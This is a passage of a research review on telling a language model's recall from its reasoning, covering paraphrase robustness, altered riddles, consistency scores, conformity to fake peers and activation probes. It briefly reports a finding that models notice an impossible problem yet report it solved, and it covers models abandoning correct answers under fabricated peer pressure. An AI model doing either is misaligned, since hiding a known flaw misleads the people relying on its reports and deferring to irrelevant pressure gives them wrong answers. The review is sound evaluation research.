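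Computer-generated variants need a reliable answer key. In the worked example from the competition, a program takes the three sides of a triangle, finds the length of a certain segment as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and returns *m* + *n*. It only tries denominators below 1,000, but with sides BC = 20, CA = 25 and AB = 7, which meet the stated constraints, the exact length is 8320/6291. The program would therefore mark the correct answer wrong. Unless the organisers restrict the inputs further, some apparent failures of robustness would be errors in the key.

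Ordinary rewording can still make a model fail if someone searches for wordings that cause errors. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to paraphrase questions so that the meaning stayed the same but the target model answered wrongly. They tested these paraphrases on factual questions that the target model had answered correctly in their original wording. GPT-5 got between 4.5% and 9.9% of the questions wrong after one paraphrase, depending on the dataset and the paraphraser. With five paraphrases of each question, it got at least one wrong for 11.9% to 26.0% of questions. Another language model judged whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some failures may come from paraphrases that changed it.

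These failures seem to be concentrated in certain questions. In the setting where GPT-5 failed 9.9% of single paraphrases, it would have failed about 41% of questions at least once in five tries if all the questions had been equally fragile, but it failed only 26.0%. So even a strong model appears to answer only some questions reliably when they are reworded, and a report of depth would have to identify which ones.

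Presenting the same problem in a different setting can affect a model's performance more than rewording it. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gave models a logic problem whose best solution fits 23 of 24 constraints. When the constraints were explicit, GPT-5.6 Sol found the solution 90% of the time and Claude Opus 5 96%. When the problem was presented as science, Opus 5 found it 27% or 79% of the time, depending on the framing. In another comparison, making the structure of the experiments explicit raised Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 92%. Opus 5 could evidently do the logic but did not always recognise that the scientific problem called for it.

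### When the remembered answer is wrong

The clearest way to separate recall from reasoning is to change a familiar question so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the second Friday to Monday, which removes the trick, and tests 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles. Nine models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions, mostly because their answers still relied on a trick that wasn't there. The 100 people tested did better on the altered versions, with 80.5% right compared with 50.5% on the originals.

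The researchers also measured memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). Differences in difficulty would not easily produce these opposite effects, so this is good evidence that recall interfered with solving the altered riddles.

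The study is weaker evidence about what the models can do at their best, because the researchers ran all nine without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that the trick had been removed, but Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. The prompts also hint at a trick, since nobody normally asks how it is possible to arrive on Friday and leave on Monday, though people saw the same hint and mostly ignored it.

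*MemoReason* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about documents. It replaced the real people, places and figures in the documents with invented ones. All nine models tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements. On questions whose answers stayed the same, the effect ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5.

An examiner can also change a problem so that it has no answer. When Golsefid's variants left out essential information, the models detected the omission at least 92% of the time. When the problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini detected it only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic and returned a number. The small Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four on ordinary problems, detected it 47% of the time.

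Newer models can do far better, at least when warned. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) paired sound engineering problems with impossible versions and tested models including Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. When warned that a problem might be flawed, five models solved the sound version and rejected the impossible one in a combined 39 of 45 pairs. The paper's main finding is that a model can notice the flaw and still report the problem as solved. This self-report failure differs from not noticing the flaw, because the model had the information and left it out.

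### Neighbor-Consistency Belief

To test how well a model understands a plain fact, an examiner can ask about related facts, since there are no numbers to change and no method to apply. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, built a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB) from the answers to such questions.

They suppose that a model holds a fact in one of two hidden states. In the structured state, the fact fits together with others the model knows, so it also answers questions about those correctly. In the unstructured state, the model has memorised the fact in isolation and does no better on related questions than it would otherwise. Nobody can observe the state directly, but Bayes' theorem gives the odds between the two once the model has answered the target question and all its neighbours correctly:

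odds of structured = prior odds × P(all neighbours right, if structured) ÷ P(all neighbours right, if unstructured)

Xu and colleagues assume that a model answers the target question equally well in both states, so its answer to that question doesn't change the odds of the structured state. They also assume that, within each state, the answers to the neighbours are independent. Suppose a model gets each neighbour right 95% of the time in the structured state and 60% of the time in the unstructured state. Eight right answers to neighbours then multiply the odds of the structured state by (0.95 ÷ 0.60)⁸, or about 40.

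The actual score is simpler. Xu and colleagues sample the target question 30 times and each neighbour 10 times, then multiply the share of correct answers on the target by the geometric mean of the shares on the *m* neighbours:

NCB = *p*(target) × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

If the model always gets the target right and gets each of eight neighbours right 90% of the time, NCB is 0.90. If five neighbours are at 0.9 and three at 0.2, it falls to about 0.51, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.64. A single neighbour at zero makes the score zero, even if the other seven are perfect. That is harsh when each neighbour gets only ten samples. If the samples are independent, a neighbour that the model gets right 20% of the time will have no correct answers in about one run in nine. With three such neighbours, as in the second example, the score would be 0 instead of roughly 0.51 about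 29% of the time.

The score also gives some credit for guessing. Two of the three kinds of neighbour are yes-or-no questions about an attribute of the answer or something that follows from it. The third asks the model to pick the answer from three options. If the kinds were equally common, guessing would earn a geometric mean of about 0.44. NCB leaves out how well a model would do without any structure, so it is not the probability that the model is in the structured state and is best used to rank facts.

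The dataset covers 2,000 facts that don't change over time, each with about eight neighbouring facts. One example concerns a railway that began in Belfast, Maine. For the target question, the researchers asked in which city in Waldo County the line originated. The model answered Belfast every time and added that Belfast is in Waldo County. When the researchers asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, the model said no. It had presumably taken the county in its first answer from the question.

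### Predicting which answers give way

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model's correct answers are easier to change when the facts have low NCB. In a pilot, they took 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They showed the model made-up answers attributed to other AI systems, all giving the same plausible wrong answer, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The model's perfect consistency on the original prompt therefore did not show that it would give the same answers when the prompt changed.

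The main experiment again used only facts that a model got right every time when asked plainly, and compared the top 35% by NCB with the bottom 35%. The figures below show how much accuracy fell, relative to its starting level, after one piece of misleading material from a peer. For the last two columns, the model got a second turn to reconsider.

| Model | Low NCB | High NCB | Low NCB, reconsidered | High NCB, reconsidered |
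|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 22.6% | 11.3% | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| OLMo2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% | 17.9% | 12.4% |

The gap appears in all four models, and with 250 facts in each Qwen3 group, it is too large in Qwen3 to be sampling noise. But it only weakly predicts whether a single fact will be kept. If we treat each Qwen3 fact as either kept or lost, knowing only which group it was in would give an AUC of about 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. The full scores might predict somewhat better, but this comparison already leaves out the middle 30% of facts, which should be the hardest to predict.

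High-NCB facts were also better known and easier. Another language model rated the popularity of each fact on a ten-point scale, and the typical high-NCB fact scored about 7, compared with about 4 for the typical low-NCB fact. Someone who knew nothing about the model being tested could therefore predict part of the gap from popularity alone. Showing that the related questions add something would require comparing facts of equal popularity. This matters in practice because measuring NCB takes roughly 110 samples per fact, while popularity requires none.

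How often Qwen3 switches to a wrong answer evidently depends a lot on the questions and the set-up, so the pilot's 33.8% is also not a general figure. In the main experiment, when every peer gave the same wrong answer, the model still got 62% of low-NCB facts and 81% of high-NCB facts right.

### Weak knowledge or deference

A model that changes its answer under pressure may have a shallow grasp of the fact, or it may be treating the other answers as evidence, which can be reasonable. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to its answer, and two independent peers both give the same different one. If each peer is right 80% of the time, and half of each peer's mistakes are this particular answer, the probability the model assigns to its original answer should fall to about 23%. The peers in the experiment were fabricated, but the model had no way to detect that.

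There are some grounds for counting the switches as failures, since the model was asked for its "own best answer based on your training", but it was also told that the task was collaborative. Another test is harder to defend as a measure of depth, because it introduced true statements as "widely repeated claims" and then countered them with false ones attributed to "verified records". It would be sensible for a person to trust verified records over their own memory of a nineteenth-century railway.

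Better evidence comes from context that is true but irrelevant. When asked which queen founded a hospital in Hawaii with King Kamehameha IV, the model correctly answered Queen Emma. It switched to Queen Victoria after a peer correctly stated that Queen Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom. That statement gave no reason to change the answer, so deference can't excuse the mistake. Here too, accuracy on low-NCB facts kept falling as the misleading statements accumulated, while accuracy on high-NCB facts stayed fairly steady.

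Peer pressure also affects a model's answer more when the alternative is nearly as good. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-6 Luna choose between two words for a sentence after seeing what its peers had chosen. On its own, the model picked "anxiety" over the expected "dread" 2% of the time, but it always picked "anxiety" when ten peers did. It never chose "haphazard" over "systematic", however many peers did. The model changed its answer when the alternative was nearly as good, rather than simply copying the majority. An examiner can therefore make a model look fragile or firm by choosing which wrong answer to suggest.

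Giving the model a second turn to reconsider reduced the losses in every row of the table, so the model could still produce some of the correct answers it had abandoned. A fairer test would include peers who are right when the model is wrong. A model that understands a subject well should accept their corrections and reject false ones, whereas one that just sticks to its answers would reject both.

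### Training a model to hold its answer

Xu and colleagues also tried to make newly learned facts less fragile. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B mostly got wrong and trained it on paraphrased questions and answers about them. They then made two copies of the trained model. The teacher copy stayed fixed and received only the question. The student copy received the question after a passage that was either about related facts or taken from unrelated web text. They trained the student to give each possible answer the same probability as the teacher did, whatever passage came first. They call this method structure-aware training.

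| Training | Accuracy without interference | Average accuracy under interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Paraphrased answers | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Answers with supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Structure-aware | 93.0% | 60.6% |

The student kept 60.6% accuracy under interference, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative. The gain is large, but the student had more training in total because it started from a model that had already completed the paraphrase training.

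It is less clear whether the student understands the facts better. The training rewards giving the same answer whatever text comes first, and a model can learn to do that by relying less on the text. The researchers' own idea of structure predicts that accuracy on the related questions should rise, but these results don't include it. The researchers acknowledge that the method could also make a model hold on to false information when the context corrects it. If developers trained a model this way and then measured its depth of understanding by how well it resists misleading peers, its score would rise even if its grasp of the facts had not changed.

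### Wrong answers that survive rewording

An answer that never changes may also be wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how often this happens on trivia questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question that gave no extra hints, and also varied the instructions and the sampling randomness. If any version produced the right answer, they counted the knowledge as accessible. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation.

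They used ten paraphrases, which they found gave nearly the same labels as 30. They classed 36% of the wrong answers as confabulations, which stayed wrong in every version. For another 62%, the model gave the right answer in at least one version, so rewording would have exposed most of the errors as unstable. The model expressed doubt about the remaining 2%.

The 62% probably overstates how much the models knew, because some correct answers could be lucky guesses. The models answered the typical question in that group correctly in only 13% to 17% of its paraphrases. A model with a 3% chance of guessing correctly would get at least one of 30 independent attempts right about 60% of the time. Robustness avoids counting one lucky answer as knowledge because it measures the share of variants answered correctly.

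A confabulation in this sense is always wrong, but the wrong answer can vary. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all agree with it. A model that judged how deeply it understands a topic by how consistent its answers are would rate such an error as highly as a fact it understood well.

Some of this stability came from the instructions. When Kim and colleagues added a version of the prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors they classed as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with some expression of doubt rose from 2% to 32%. One expression of doubt in any version was enough to move an error from the first group to the second, so the models may still have answered confidently most of the time. Seven detection methods that rely on signs of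 uncertainty missed about half of the remaining errors on average.

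## What a model's activations show about recall and reasoning

Testing a model's understanding with variants takes many samples per question, and some wrong answers still go undetected. The model's activations might offer a quicker test. These are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token the model reads, with 4,096 numbers per list in Llama 3.1 8B. If the activations behind a memorised answer differ from those behind an answer the model could extend to new cases, the model could learn to report the difference. Otherwise, it could only tell which kind of answer it had by trying variants on itself.

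### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest designs to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They saved the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything, and then marked its answer. Next they averaged the activations for the questions it got right and for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages, *w*, is a direction from "wrong" to "right". A new question with activations *h* gets the score

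score = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* ÷ ‖*w*‖

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*.

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (4, 2) on questions it got right and (1, −2) on those it got wrong. Then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new question with activations (4.5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (2, 1), so its score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. The positive score means the question resembles those the model got right.

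Researchers test a probe on questions left out of its training, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in a few hundred examples. They usually report its AUC. They can also train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels, which should bring the AUC down to about 0.5.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the model's choice. The first probe was more accurate than the model on every benchmark, so the activations held information that did not determine the model's output. Some of that advantage may have come from training the probe on the answer key, since it could learn how right options tend to look in a particular dataset.

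Researchers test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. One method, called steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a linear probe could detect whether a model's arithmetic reasoning was correct, but steering along the probe's direction did not consistently improve the reasoning. Failed steering doesn't prove that the information is unused, because moving every activation along one straight line is a crude way to change that information.

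A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than its label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy, but each type came from its own dataset. After they removed everything that the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length could linearly predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, or chance. They concluded that the probe had detected only the format. That conclusion is too strong, because removing the differences between datasets was bound to remove any differences between reasoning types as well. In their steering test, five of the 20 random directions matched or beat the chosen one, which is better but still weak evidence against a real difference in reasoning.

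### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, define memorisation as poor performance on systematically modified versions of familiar problems, a definition close to low robustness. But they labelled the questions for their probe without using this definition. GPT-4o rated each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning. Questions rated above 0.5 went into the reasoning group, along with GSM8K and a multilingual version of it. Questions from a set of factual trivia and a Chinese humanities exam went into the memory group.

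A single direction, the difference between the two groups' average activations, separated the groups in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. A question's position along this direction also correlated with GPT-4o's rating, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama and 0.75 in Mistral. Programming problems, which seem to need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the groups.

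They then steered each model towards reasoning on the reasoning questions and towards recall on the memory questions, choosing the steering strength on separate validation questions. Across the four models and six benchmarks, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 comparisons and stayed level in the other two. The largest gain was on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. On GSM8K the gains were only 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. All the comparisons were with the unsteered model, so they don't show how much steering along a random direction, tuned in the same way, would have helped.

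A smaller experiment has a similar weakness. Hong and colleagues picked 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the opposite side of the boundary from GPT-4o's rating. Steering the activations across the boundary raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. But because every answer started out wrong, any intervention that changed the answers could raise the score but not lower it.

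The result most relevant to depth comes from comparing GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which gives GSM8K problems new details. When Hong and colleagues steered models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Weak steering in that direction slightly improved GSM8K scores. The researchers suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly answering from memory. The results are consistent with this, but they compare whole datasets. For a model's report to be useful, its activations on an individual GSM8K problem would need to predict whether it could solve that problem's variants.

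The direction also separates kinds of question, and a model can have a deep or a shallow grasp of either kind. In one of the researchers' examples, Llama was asked how fast a sound wave travels through air if its frequency is four times that of another wave. It first reasoned its way to a quarter of the speed. After they steered it towards recall, it answered as someone who understood sound would, saying correctly that the speed stays the same because it depends on the medium.

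The wording of the questions may account for much of the separation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) repeated the comparison in the small model Qwen3-0.6B with 400 maths and trivia questions, chosen so that the two groups had similar lengths. One direction separated the groups with an AUC of 1.00, but a classifier that saw only which words appeared in each question reached 0.991, so wording alone could account for nearly all of the separation. The model may still process the two groups differently, and the wording doesn't explain why steering worked in the larger models.

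Nabi also compared the model with a third-party version trained further on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a reward. A direction recomputed for this version still separated the questions perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the old one averaged 0.453, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Developers who rely on such a direction would therefore need to recheck it after each round of training.

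### Nearly the same input, different behaviour

Researchers can avoid comparing different kinds of question by looking for cases where a model recalls an answer on one occasion and works it out on another. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) created such cases in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* by training models on associations that conflict with the task. They count a response as memorised if it repeats a trained answer that is wrong in the current context, and as generalised if it is correct and did not appear in training.

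One task gives statements such as "Rose is eagle. Rose is crimson. Vicky is eagle." The model should infer that Vicky is crimson, but training might have linked Vicky with red. The other task asks for the sum of four numbers. When the third and fourth numbers form one of ten particular pairs, the model learned in training to give an arbitrary code instead.

The researchers then reordered the statements, or swapped the first two numbers, and kept the pairs of inputs where this changed the model's behaviour. Both inputs in a pair mean the same thing and contain the same words, so vocabulary can't explain a difference in activations. Classifiers trained on these pairs could tell the two behaviours apart, and worked much better in the later layers than in the early ones.

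The researchers also shifted the neurons most closely associated with each behaviour. The table shows how often this switched the model from one behaviour to the other.

| Task | Model | From memorised to generalised | From generalised to memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring colours | GPT-2 Medium | 83.7% | 35.8% |
| Inferring colours | Llama 3.2 3B | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Adding numbers | GPT-2 | 70.3% | 67.6% |
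| Adding numbers | Llama 3.2 3B | 92.3% | 66.7% |

The neurons still worked after the researchers repeated Llama's extra training with a different random seed, with success rates between 54.8% and 77.1%. They transferred less well between tasks. Neurons found with the colour task turned memorised answers into correct sums only 15.4% of the time, and correct sums into memorised answers 9.3% of the time. So these results don't support a general switch between recall and reasoning.

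Huang and colleagues compare this with random shifts, which never produced either the memorised answer or the correct one. This makes the control less informative than it looks, because it suggests that the random shifts disrupted the model's answers in general. They ranged up to the largest shift in the targeted intervention, so they were probably larger on average. A better control would use random shifts small enough to leave the output intact. This matters because the models were already close to switching, as the effect of reordering a few statements shows.

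The experiment also can't cover fluent recall of a right answer, since memorised answers are wrong by definition.

### Working out the right answer and giving the memorised one

Recall and reasoning can also happen together. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on tasks in which 5% of the training answers were wrong. Memorisation here means reproducing one of those wrong answers, which the model could get only from the training example. In the addition task, the model was trained on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the correct answer, so a partly correct calculation couldn't produce it.

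The addition model learned to add before it memorised the wrong labels in its training data. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled problems, even though it had never seen those correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong labels at about step 5,000, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while still solving new sums.

The researchers then used the logit lens on the finished four-layer model, applying its final output step to the activations of earlier layers to read off the first digit of each answer. At layer 2, this gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. By layer 3, it gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorised one about 100%. The model had evidently done at least some of the calculation before replacing the result with the memorised answer.

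The other task has two steps, such as naming the crush of Adam's mentor. An eight-layer model must find the mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. When the model had memorised a wrong final name, a linear probe could still recover the correct one more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Du and colleagues also removed the information about the mentor from the activations. This made the model substantially less likely to give the memorised name, even though it could have linked the whole question directly to that name without finding Drew. The effect was smaller than on questions where the model had to work out the answer.

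The addition model sometimes memorised an error through a slight change in an existing neuron. One neuron was active for sums including those between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3,536 + 4,028, which is 7,564, its activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, which helped the model give the memorised wrong answer, 6,108.

These models are tiny and answer without writing out any steps. Still, they show why detecting reasoning inside a model isn't enough, because a probe could correctly detect that the model had computed the sum even when the answer came from memory. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' finding about neurons, since a few neurons may determine which answer the model gives even if recall and reasoning share most of their mechanisms.

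### Predicting success from the question alone

A signal of correctness would be easier to use than a signal of reasoning, because researchers can check it against an answer key. Kadavath and colleagues developed an early version, P(IK), but they trained the whole model to produce it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues left their six models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, unchanged. They trained a probe for each model on trivia, then tested it on other subjects.

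They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier trained to predict, from the text of the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. The table gives the mean AUC over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on activations | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
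| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the question text alone predicted correctness slightly better than the activations did, so the probe's success there may not depend on anything specific to the model. The probe did better than the text when the subject changed. Comparing probes on different models is a more direct way to test whether that advantage reflects something about the model itself. No method worked well on the GSM8K math problems, which is evidence against a single correctness signal that covers both facts and reasoning.

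The stated confidence figures are averages too. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.913 on simple arithmetic, better than its probe's 0.835. On trivia, its stated confidence reached only 0.580, against 0.826 for the probe. So even for this model, stated confidence on trivia mostly didn't reflect the information in its activations about whether it would answer correctly.

Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and they tended to do so on questions with very low probe scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think this suggests the direction captures something like confidence. They acknowledge that their measure of correctness does not exclude memorisation. Questions A and B from the earlier example would both be labelled correct in the probe's training data, even though they differ in robustness. A probe for depth would need to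 be trained with robustness as the label, much as in the AIMO competition.

### When an error looks like recall

A correctness probe may work because most wrong answers come from missing knowledge. A model that knows little about an obscure person picks a plausible city when asked where that person was born. But if it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is using Obama's strong association with a city that is not his birthplace. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe can tell this kind of error from a correct answer.

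Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual sentences to complete. To sort the errors, they blocked each model from passing information from the subject of the sentence, such as "Barack Obama", to the point where it writes the answer. They then measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. They called an error associated if this change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

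For each kind of error, they trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors and tested them on 200 of each.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
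| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether it is right. Some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers comes from their method, which selects errors that rely on the subject at least as heavily as a typical correct answer does. They acknowledge this for the flow of information from the subject, but point out that changing other parts of the model also affected the two groups similarly. The detection results matter regardless of how the errors were chosen, because they identify errors that a probe would usually miss. But an AUC of 0.69 is above chance, so the activations do contain some information about whether a recalled answer is true.

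Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. People probably ask about these subjects more often, and a model's answers about them also seem most trustworthy.

The researchers then trained Llama to refuse when it would otherwise make an error. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new ones. But it refused 28% of the associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones. Both models are fairly old, and the task covers only short factual completions. Within that task, a report based on how strongly the model recalls an answer would be most misleading when the stored association is strong and false.

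### Truth probes on altered statements

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to test whether a model's activations still separate true statements from false ones after superficial changes to the text. The researchers added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into Yoda's word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have."

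If a probe trained on ordinary statements fails on altered ones, the model may still encode the information in a form that was absent from the probe's training data. Haller and colleagues therefore trained and tested a new probe on each altered set. They used linear probes and small neural networks, as well as P(True), for which they prompted the model to judge whether a statement was correct. They analysed more than 2,000 probes in ten models, using simple true-or-false statements and three question sets: MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA.

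They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(token *i* | earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token in a statement a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. The researchers fitted a line to the AUC and average perplexity of each version. A negative slope means that true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less predictable.

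On the original true-or-false statements, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 with all three methods. Its slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two kinds of activation probe and −0.64 for P(True). Results vary a great deal across the ten models.

| Model | Neural-network probe, true-or-false statements | P(True), true-or-false statements | Neural-network probe, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | +0.29 |
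| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.12 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.70 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 |

Both Gemma slopes on MMLU are indistinguishable from zero, although Haller and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across models. A flat slope doesn't necessarily mean robust knowledge, because an AUC that starts low has little room to fall. The researchers left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, since its AUC started at only 0.59.

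The size of the slopes is also hard to interpret. The paper calls them standardised, but a slope between two fully standardised variables equals their correlation and can't be below −1. Some of the slopes are far below −1, so they must be on another scale. If they depend on the range of perplexities, a large model could have a steeper slope because its perplexity rises less when the text changes. That would weaken the suggestion that Llama 70B has the least robust knowledge.

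Comparing two methods within the same model avoids this problem, because both slopes use the same perplexities. For Llama 70B, the AUC of the neural-network probe fell about four times as steeply as that of P(True). The model could apparently still judge many altered statements that the probe could no longer separate into true and false. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. A model that needs extra steps to process typos might produce the same information in a later layer.

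The decline also appeared on MMLU questions that Llama 8B had answered correctly in their original form. The probe's slope was −0.67 for those questions and −0.53 for the full set, and the P(True) slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. A correct answer therefore didn't guarantee that the question's truth would remain readable after the wording changed. The result doesn't show that the model would still have answered the altered questions correctly, so the activations and the answers may have deteriorated together.

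### Unfamiliar text or hard reading?

Perplexity is only a stand-in for how much similar text a model has seen. Haller and colleagues checked it with OLMo, whose training data is public, by counting how often six-token sequences from the statements appeared there. Across 12 versions of the true-or-false statements, these counts had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity. This is reasonable support for using perplexity, but with so few versions the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.91 to −0.19. When they replaced perplexity with these counts, the AUC still fell as the text became rarer.

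Translation complicates this explanation. It barely changed Llama 8B's perplexity but reduced the AUC more than the other changes that resulted in a similar perplexity. The model may know less in French and Spanish than in English, or may store some facts in a way that depends on the language. Mistakes by the translation software could also have changed what some statements meant, and perplexity doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

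Subjects that started out less predictable weren't more fragile, either. Electrical engineering had an average perplexity of about 19 and a slope of −0.20, while US history had a perplexity of about 6 and a slope of −1.80. The history questions were some of the longest, averaging 215 words against about 19 for engineering, which may partly explain the steeper slope. The engineering probe also started with an AUC of only 0.64, so it had less room to drop.

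Typos and stray punctuation test reading as well as knowledge. A typo in a name can hide who the statement is about, and punctuation after every five characters breaks words into unfamiliar tokens. Yoda's word order is a cleaner test of knowledge because the words stay intact, and the AUC fell there too. To tell whether errors on sentences with typos come from poor reading or weak knowledge, researchers could ask the model to restore the original sentence before judging whether it is true. If the model restored the sentence correctly but still misjudged it, poor reading would not explain the error.

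## Whether a model knows more about its own competence than an outsider

A model's report of how deeply it understands a topic can be accurate without containing anything specific to that model. Language models do better on famous topics than on obscure ones, so a model that claims a firm grasp of the French Revolution and a weak grasp of Bulgarian coinage will probably be right. Anyone familiar with language models could predict this without asking the model. A prediction like this, based on facts about the questions or about models in general, is a generic baseline.

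A model has privileged access to its own competence if it has information about that competence that an outsider with the same public evidence lacks. Such access needs to be tested for because even a successful probe on a model's own activations may detect nothing specific to that model, as the trivia results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues showed.

A generic report can still help someone decide which answers to check, but it fails where a model differs from other models. Suppose most models can answer question B from the earlier example in nearly any form, but the model described there cannot. A generic report would wrongly rate B as well understood by that model.

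### What counts as a fair outsider

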